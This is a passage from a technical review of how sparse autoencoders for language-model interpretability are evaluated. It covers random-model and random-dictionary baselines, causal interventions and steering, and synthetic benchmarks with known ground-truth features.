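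Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether automated scores detect this difference. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input:

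| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, from before training | Random, from before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, scaled to match the trained ones | Random, scaled to match the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, scaled to match the trained ones |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

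Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE. In the fuzzing test, it then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in an example were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which is consistent with the one-layer result. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered could not be used to compare them, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

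The interpretability score was also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs that had only twice as many latents as activation dimensions, with four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations much worse than the standard ones but had similar interpretability scores.

The overlap in the largest model may be partly due to short training. Its SAEs had about 262,000 latents and were trained on 100 million tokens, or about 380 per latent, while Koriagin and colleagues needed about 1,200 tokens per latent at the same L0 on a model of similar size. Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison with a billion tokens and got similar results, but on smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

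### Why sparse structure survives random weights

Random layers can leave the sparse structure of their input intact. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ lists their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The feature directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the feature strengths are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can look for the same features along the new directions.

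In text, the identity of the current token is one such sparse feature. Even random embeddings give each token a fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector to later layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the token "papers" even if the model has learned nothing. The control model draws a new vector each time "papers" occurs, so its activations contain no consistent pattern for the word. Its near-chance scores suggest that the random models' latents were interpretable mainly because each token had a fixed vector.

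Random layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the output. The SAEs could describe this output almost as sparsely as the network's output from sparse inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mostly preserve the sparsity of their inputs or add to it.

The result may not extend to other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess models, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that words for rare concepts are themselves rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear as a sparse pattern in the input.

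### Single tokens and broader concepts

The models did differ in how many different tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this by computing the entropy of each latent's activation across the tokens in its strongest examples, using the same formula that Bereska and colleagues applied across latents. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 1.39.

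In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way. One latent from a random model fired on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions, although its automated description mentioned people with authority over something. A latent from the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

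High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since a latent that fires on an arbitrary mixture of tokens also has high entropy. The control's latents had consistently high entropy and low interpretability scores. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to be harder to explain. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

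A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave the same explanation for the similar scores. A language model can easily predict where a single-token latent fires, so a dictionary full of such latents scores well on average. The commenter also noted that Bricken and colleagues had already found these latents in a random model.

This objection weakens the claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, but Heap and colleagues do not make that claim. The first version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, while the current title is about the metrics. They give strong evidence that an average interpretability score can miss the difference between a trained and a random model. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with their random GPT-2 that reproducibility does detect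 this difference.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
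- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely, and each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens and scored it on reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others. For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

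| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with 1 latent | Probing with 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder and frozen encoder explained about 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, compared with 0.85 after full training.

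### Do the baselines match full training?

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse at causal editing. The other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing.

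The paper's own significance tests covered three sites in two language models. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal, because each SAE had only three seeds.

The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest overall, is only partly random. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, training can move the latent to

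$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can reach about 0.6 by turning towards the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a randomly initialized dictionary has almost no chance of containing a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature. Soft-frozen latents therefore cannot align closely with arbitrary features, but their constraint still permits partial alignment.

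Under a tighter constraint, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned component can be at most 0.31, yet the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. This supports the paper's claim that the test does not require accurate decoder directions. But completely freezing the same kind of decoder lowered the score to 0.562, and explained variance fell from 0.691 to 0.430, so even a small learned component makes a large difference.

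The frozen decoder in the table isn't purely random either, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. The directions therefore tend to align with those in which activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, the autoencoder explained 0.43 of the variance instead of 0.57. Its encoder was also fully trained. Interpretability and probing scores measure when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, so they can be high because the encoder has learned to detect a concept, even if the decoder direction is wrong.

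The frozen encoder is a better test of whether interpretable latents require a learned encoder. Only about 30 percent of its BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, but this shows that some latents can be interpretable without one. The activations still come from a trained language model, which may place related texts close together. If it does, a high threshold along a random direction can select texts on a single topic.

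The probing result is the best evidence that a standard score can be high without a well-learned dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a labelled concept by chance. But the benchmark may also be too noisy to detect a modest advantage. Chanin reran it on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma and found that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the 0.029 gap here. Averaging over seeds lowers that threshold, but the fully trained SAE's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.026. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five could reliably detect a difference of 0.004.

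The paper by Korznikov and colleagues seems to have no dedicated published rebuttal, but its conclusion has become more cautious. In the February 2026 version, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML abstract, they conclude instead that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The experiments support this narrower claim much better.

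### Reporting a score with its null value

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a failed dictionary would get. In one run on Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The causal-editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing would get about 0.5. On this model, the soft-frozen score of 0.521 is weak evidence about whether random directions are as good as learned ones, because even the fully trained SAE scored only slightly higher than the failed one.

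On layer 12 of Gemma, a frozen-encoder SAE that explained no variance scored 0.423, while a fully trained SAE scored 0.722. The test is much more informative there, although the raw scores alone do not show why.

The same problem affects measures of reproducibility. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between training runs with that between random dictionaries. When training was short, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5 percent of the random value.

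*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning the comparison with random models into a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised models and count the number $c$ that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

Even if no random model scores as high as the trained one, reaching $p = 0.05$ takes 19 random models, which requires a lot of compute when each needs its own SAE. The outcome also depends on which score is used. Pythia-6.9B might fail this test on average interpretability but pass it on a measure that gives higher scores to latents that are both interpretable and responsive to many tokens.

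Using a random language model shows how much of a score the text and the network's architecture can produce without any learning by the model. Freezing the dictionary shows how much of the score remains when the language model is trained but part of the SAE cannot learn. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing them separately on each metric. An SAE with absorbed or mixed latents could still beat every baseline, so doing so would not show that a dictionary is correct.

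Bricken and colleagues pointed to latents' effects on the model's predictions as evidence that the text alone cannot produce. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations gets no information about how later layers use them. So if switching off a latent changes the predictions as its description implies, that agreement must come from the language model.

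## Does the model use the latents?

A latent that fires only on French text shows that the activations contain information about French, but the model's later layers may not use that latent's direction. Suppose two entries of the activation vector are both 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and the later layers respond only to the second. A latent along the first entry detects French perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. Researchers have to change a latent and measure the effect on the model's predictions to find out whether the model uses it.

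### Four interventions

Most interventions move the activation $x$ along the latent's decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \Delta\, d_i .$$

Three of them differ only in the size of the step $\Delta$:

- Zeroing removes the latent's contribution, so $\Delta = -f_i(x)$.
- Patching gives the latent the value it has on another input $x^*$, so $\Delta = f_i(x^*) - f_i(x)$.
- Steering adds a fixed amount $c$, even on tokens where the latent is inactive.

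The fourth method estimates the effect without running the edited model. If $m$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", then

$$m(x') - m(x) \approx \Delta\,(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i).$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent at once, whereas direct tests need a separate run for each.

The estimate fails when the effect is far from linear. Suppose $m$ equals the latent's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Zeroing a latent with an activation of 3 lowers $m$ by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that the simple estimate was accurate in most of a small model but too low in its earliest layers. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the original and replacement activations, which gives an estimated change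 of −1.2 in this example.

### Keeping the reconstruction error out of the result

Replacing $x$ with an edited reconstruction applies the edit but also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) measured the effect of this deletion in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* by inserting reconstructions without editing any latent. They tested how much of the model's knowledge of cities' countries and continents remained. At layer 1, on one set of prompts, 95 percent remained with OpenAI's TopK SAE, 56 percent with a standard L1-trained SAE and 1 percent with one of the end-to-end SAEs.

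The remedy is to compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ first and add it back after the edit, which gives the formula for $x'$ above. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an edit that changes no latent then leaves the activation exactly as it was.

If the program recomputes $e$ from $\hat{x}$ when estimating gradients, any change in a latent changes $\hat{x}$ and $e$ by opposite amounts, so every gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating $e$ as a constant.

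Keeping the reconstruction error means that later layers still receive whatever information it contains, so a latent may look unimportant only because the error duplicates its information.

### Circuits made of latents

Marks and colleagues used these tools to trace how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and treated each latent and each error vector as a node in a network. Using pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimated each node's effect on the choice of verb and kept the nodes with the largest effects. The result is a circuit $C$, which they scored by its faithfulness,

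$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average output when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its mean value, $m(\varnothing)$ is the average output when all nodes are fixed at their mean values, and $m(M)$ is the full model's average output.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, the best achievable performance fell sharply. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

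Their reverse test is more convincing. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the model's performance even when all the errors stayed in place, whereas doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds of them. The latents therefore contributed something that the errors could not replace.

The best evidence that latents are causally meaningful comes from the same paper. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. Its circuit contained 67 latents. They inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as those promoting female-associated words, and zeroed them. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses:

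| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed by measured effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed by measured effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
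| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect, a method that required gender labels on the balanced set. The descriptions must therefore have captured much of what the latents did in the classifier. But the judges looked at both the texts that activate each latent and the tokens that became more or less likely when they zeroed it.

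### How concentrated are the effects?

If a model's computation is sparse, removing one true feature should change only a few predictions. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by zeroing latents one at a time at layer 8. They recorded the change in the score of each of the $V$ vocabulary tokens at 16 positions. They subtracted the median change at each position, because raising all scores equally leaves the probabilities the same. They then measured how widely the remaining changes $\delta$ were spread:

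$$\frac{1}{16V}\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2 .$$

If a latent changes a tenth of the scores by equal amounts and doesn't change the rest, the result is 10 percent. The result was 10 to 14 percent for SAE latents and 60 percent for single entries of the residual stream, which is close to the 64 percent expected for random changes. Raising $k$ made the effects more concentrated, except at $k = 512$, where they became more diffuse again.

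The latents' effects are thus much more concentrated than those of arbitrary directions. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 10 percent is still about 80,000 changed scores. The measure also doesn't account for which tokens change, so a latent could do well on it even if its effects are unrelated to its description.

### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

Edits made to a model with an SAE may work badly because the SAE's latents are wrong or because no sparse dictionary would work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, separated these possibilities on a task that researchers had already analysed in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

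Such a prompt has three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name and their order. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "Mary as recipient" is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. They changed the recipient by subtracting that direction and adding the one for another name. At least 80 percent of the time, the model then made the same prediction as it did with activations from a real prompt containing the new value. A good sparse dictionary therefore exists for this task.

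For SAEs, Makelov and colleagues used a search to choose which latents to remove and add on each prompt, whether or not those latents had a clear meaning. With SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. SAEs trained on general web text often required editing 32 or more, and the edits sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did no better than task-trained ones whose decoder directions stayed random. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better training might narrow the gap.

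Other results were more favourable. Many latents matched a simple description of the names or their order. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only these latents often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it.

Makelov and colleagues also found a clear case of SAEs missing something the model uses. At one attention head, the recipient's name and the repeated name affect the answer about equally, but the SAEs learned many latents for recipients and few for repeated names. The recipient directions were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, latents for the repeated names began to appear. They call this effect feature occlusion. It supports Braun and colleagues' objection to training on squared error. Braun and colleagues also found the opposite fault in GPT-2, where an ordinary SAE faithfully reconstructs a direction that has little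 effect on the model.

### Changing one fact and leaving others alone

If a latent represents the country a city is in, patching its value from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a benchmark with five kinds of entity, including more than 3,500 cities. The comparison with random dictionaries used this benchmark as its causal-editing test, and an edit that does nothing scores about 50 percent on it.

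On Llama 2 7B, an SAE scored 48.6 percent on entities not used to choose its latents, compared with 40.5 percent for replacing the whole activation. The best method, which learns a subspace by training directly on successful edits, scored 60.1 percent. The design put the SAE at a disadvantage because its edits discarded the reconstruction error and a classifier chose its latents by how well they predicted a fact rather than by their effect on the output.

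Chaudhary and Geiger removed the second handicap by training a mask to choose the latents whose edits worked best. They used 40 cities that GPT-2 small knew and tried to change a city's country without changing its continent:

| Units edited at layer 1 | Country changed correctly | Continent preserved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95% | 51% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% |
| Learned subspace | 94% | 93% |

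The subspace result shows that the model represents the two facts separately enough to edit one alone. The best SAE separated them only slightly better than neurons did, and the other three SAEs did worse than neurons at every layer tested. Reconstruction error cannot explain much of this poor separation, because the best SAE's reconstructions preserved 95 percent of the model's knowledge. Korznikov and colleagues found that a mostly random decoder can match a trained one on this test, so a higher score would not prove that an SAE's directions were right.

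### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Researchers who want to steer a model towards a concept usually look for a latent that detects it. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering, the SAE method uses the latent that best predicts the concept's presence, as *Position* describes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this latent is often the wrong one for steering.

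A latent's input and output scores both use a list of the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would favour if the model converted it straight into token scores. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how far the list's highest-ranked token rises in rank and probability when the latent is amplified on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

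Among 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. One latent at layer 8 fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

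The low output scores in early layers may be partly due to the method. Later layers transform an early latent's direction many times, so the latent could promote tokens that are not on its list. Arad and colleagues reply that the lists for early latents are often coherent, but a coherent list doesn't necessarily describe the latent's effect.

Their steering results don't depend on this point. On AxBench, dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The higher averages cover only the latents that passed the filter, so they don't show that every concept has a latent that steers well.

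*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that ranking latents by activation statistics misses some that steer just as well, perhaps because splitting has divided the concept among several latents. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) proposes learning from gradients for interventions and from activation values for detection. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should judge steering by how an edit spreads through the rest of the model, because this can't be determined from the contexts in which a latent fires.

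The effect can also change with the strength of the edit, so a test at one strength can miss part of it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples contained statements such as "as an AI". Without steering, the model made such disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. With a moderate amount of the latent added, it answered more like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. With twice as much, the disclaimers disappeared.

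### When an effect misleads

Strong steering can push activations far outside their usual range. In the Qwen experiments, activations had an average length of about 1,600, and the edits added vectors up to 1,000 long. A change that large may make the model break down whatever its direction. Patching keeps each latent at a value it takes on actual inputs, but it can still create combinations of latents that never occur together.

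Redundancy causes the opposite problem, making latents the model uses look unimportant. If either of two latents is enough to produce an output, zeroing only one changes nothing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report what may be a case of this. Suppressing any one of three latents, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled the text with placeholders.

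They checked whether the size of the edit was to blame by adding random vectors that distorted the activations equally. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 texts after the joint edit but in only 6 of 2,400 after random ones, so the direction of the edit clearly matters. But this does not prove that the model needs the three latents to write recipes. They had selected latents that are more active on introspective questions than on practical instructions, so subtracting a large fixed amount from a recipe's activations probably does much more than switch them off.

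An edit can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three-entry activations, $(2, 0, 1)$ on input A and $(0, 0, 0)$ on input B. The output is the sum of the second and third entries, so it is 1 on A and 0 on B, and the third entry causes the whole difference. If a latent's encoder and decoder both point along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, patching its value from A into B gives $(1, 1, 0)$, and the output rises to 1, as on A. The latent detects the difference through the first entry, which has no effect on the output, and changes the output through the second, which is normally 0.

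Zeroing the latent on A is just as misleading. The activation becomes $(1, -1, 1)$ and the output falls from 1 to 0, which makes it look as if the model relied on the latent. Patching the entries one at a time reveals the mistake, because only patching the third changes the output. In a language model, nobody knows in advance how to divide a latent's direction into such parts.

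## How many true features do dictionaries recover when the truth is known?

Researchers can test an SAE by training it on a system whose features they already know. They can use a network trained on something simple enough to describe completely, such as a board game, or generate artificial activations from a list of feature directions. They then compare the latents with the known features and count the matches. Much of the evidence about absorption and hedging came from small versions of this test, using toy models with at most a few dozen features.

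### Scoring a match

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. It is the average cosine similarity over the best one-to-one pairing of latents with true features. The comparison of two training runs uses the same calculation, but pairs the latents with those of another dictionary. If there are fewer latents than features, the unpaired features don't lower the score.

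Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also score whether latents fire at the right times. They treat each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction, compute its F1 score, and average the scores over the latents.

Suppose that features A, B and C are perpendicular. In 1,000 inputs, A occurs 100 times, B occurs on 40 of those 100, and C occurs 50 times. An SAE has learned three latents:

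| Latent | Direction | Fires on | Cosine with its partner | F1 for its closest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The 60 inputs with A but not B | 1.00 (A) | 0.75 (A) |
| 2 | 0.8 A + 0.6 B | The 40 inputs with A and B | 0.60 (B) | 0.57 (A) |
| 3 | 0.28 B + 0.96 C | 45 inputs with C and 15 others | 0.96 (C) | 0.82 (C) |

The MCC is (1.00 + 0.60 + 0.96)/3, or 0.85, and the average F1 is 0.71. Latent 2 fires exactly when B is present, but it gets a low F1 because its direction is closer to A.

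Many studies instead count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction exceeds a threshold, a convention that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes. This SAE recovers two of the three features at a threshold of 0.8 and all three at 0.5.

### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other only on lists of Othello moves, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Linear probes can read the position of the pieces from both models' activations, so the models must keep track of the board. The researchers defined one known feature for each kind of piece on each square, giving 768 for chess and 128 for Othello. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of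 eight layers.

Their first score, coverage, measures whether single latents match the listed properties:

$$\frac{1}{\lvert \mathcal{G} \rvert} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the list, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is a detector that is on when latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum activation.

Their second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents to share a property. On 1,000 games, the researchers found every latent that was right at least 95 percent of the time when it indicated a given piece on a given square. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that piece whenever any of those latents fired, and computed the F1 of the predicted board. The best results were:

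| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs found structure that the models had learned, because SAEs on a model with random weights did far worse. But few latents matched a single property well. High reconstruction with low coverage suggests that many latents were precise but narrow. For example, a latent for a common arrangement of pieces correctly indicates each piece in it but misses the same pieces in other arrangements.

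SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the older measures, loss recovered and L0, but the wider SAEs had better coverage and reconstruction scores.

The main weakness is that people chose the properties. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track the board from the point of view of the player to move, for example "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". They therefore used only activations from just before White's move, where the two descriptions agree. Other mismatches could remain. The probes show that the activations contain the position of every piece, but not that the models have a separate feature for each piece on each square. Coverage of about 0.5 could mean that the SAE missed half of the models' features, or that the models represent the board with different features from the ones people chose.

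### Sixteen thousand planted features

Synthetic data remove this doubt because researchers define the features themselves. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each input contains 34 features on average. The most common feature occurs on about 40 percent of inputs and the rarest on 0.05 percent. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only when its parent does and never with its siblings. The features also have weak random correlations with one another.

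A feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A thousandfold increase in features changes the overlap little, because the overlap depends strongly on the dimension and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

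The researchers trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models probably always have fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs came between them. The overall pattern held with stronger correlations and with deeper trees. When feature strengths varied very widely, however, L1-trained SAEs had the best MCC, which the researchers could not explain.

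The highest F1 for the SAEs was about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974, so a linear detector could use information that the SAEs did not capture. Changing L0 did not close the gap, because a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision.

In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a follow-up post from the benchmark's developers, an AI agent running experiments with occasional human guidance raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Its most original change added a correction step to the encoder that adjusts the latents' activations according to what the first reconstruction missed. Using more than a few such steps improved reconstruction but made the latents match the true features less well.

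Better encoding cannot fully correct the directions in a dictionary this narrow. In the post, a decoder with 4,096 directions reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when it was trained on the true feature strengths, so that every latent fired perfectly. Hedging is a likely reason, since the decoder has no other way to represent parts of the 12,288 features that have no latent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with one latent per feature, which removes this limit.

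The improvements have not clearly carried over to language models. The new encoder broke down on these models with the setting that worked best on synthetic data, and with a weaker correction its effect was hard to distinguish from noise. The author suspects that the agent tuned its design too closely to one synthetic model.

### Why matching pursuit reconstructs well

A matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. At each step it picks the latent whose decoder direction $d$ has the largest dot product with the residual $r_t$, which starts as the whole activation, and updates the residual to

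$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d \cdot r_t)\, d .$$

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposed the design for hierarchical features, so that after the SAE subtracts a general feature, later steps can pick out the more specific ones.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each step reduces the reconstruction error. If $d$ has length 1, the squared error falls by $(d \cdot r_t)^2$, whether or not $d$ is a true feature. When the space contains many directions, at least one will always overlap with the remaining error. In one step, the best of 4,096 random directions would remove about 1.7 percent of the squared error in 768 dimensions and about 5 percent in 256. These SAEs take 25 steps when L0 is 25.

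Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed. As the overlap between features grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less of the variance. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlap between features to lower reconstruction error without learning the features.

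*Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs* reports a similar pattern on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same L0, but they did worse on k-sparse probing, with both 1 and 16 latents, and had much more absorption. Some took about a day to train, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. The post describes these results as informal, but they agree with Cao and colleagues' finding of more absorption on GPT-2.

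### High explained variance, few features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler but more crowded test, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were present at once, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In one version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK SAE found 3. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its fixed number of active latents, which leaves less room for other solutions.

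In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

The second result looks worse than it is because it counts every feature equally. With these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. Nearly all the features TopK missed may therefore be ones that hardly ever appear. Rarity doesn't explain the failures of the other three designs, because they also failed when all features were equally common.

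Crowding probably explains some of their difficulty. If each present feature has a strength of about 1, the dot product of an activation with an absent feature's direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. On a typical input, about 40 absent features would have dot products above 1, twice the number of features present. In SynthSAEBench, the corresponding standard deviation is $\sqrt{34/768}$, or 0.21 of a typical strength, and the dot product for an absent feature almost never exceeds a typical strength. But TopK's success shows that an SAE can learn the directions even in the crowded space.

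### Two rankings of the same designs

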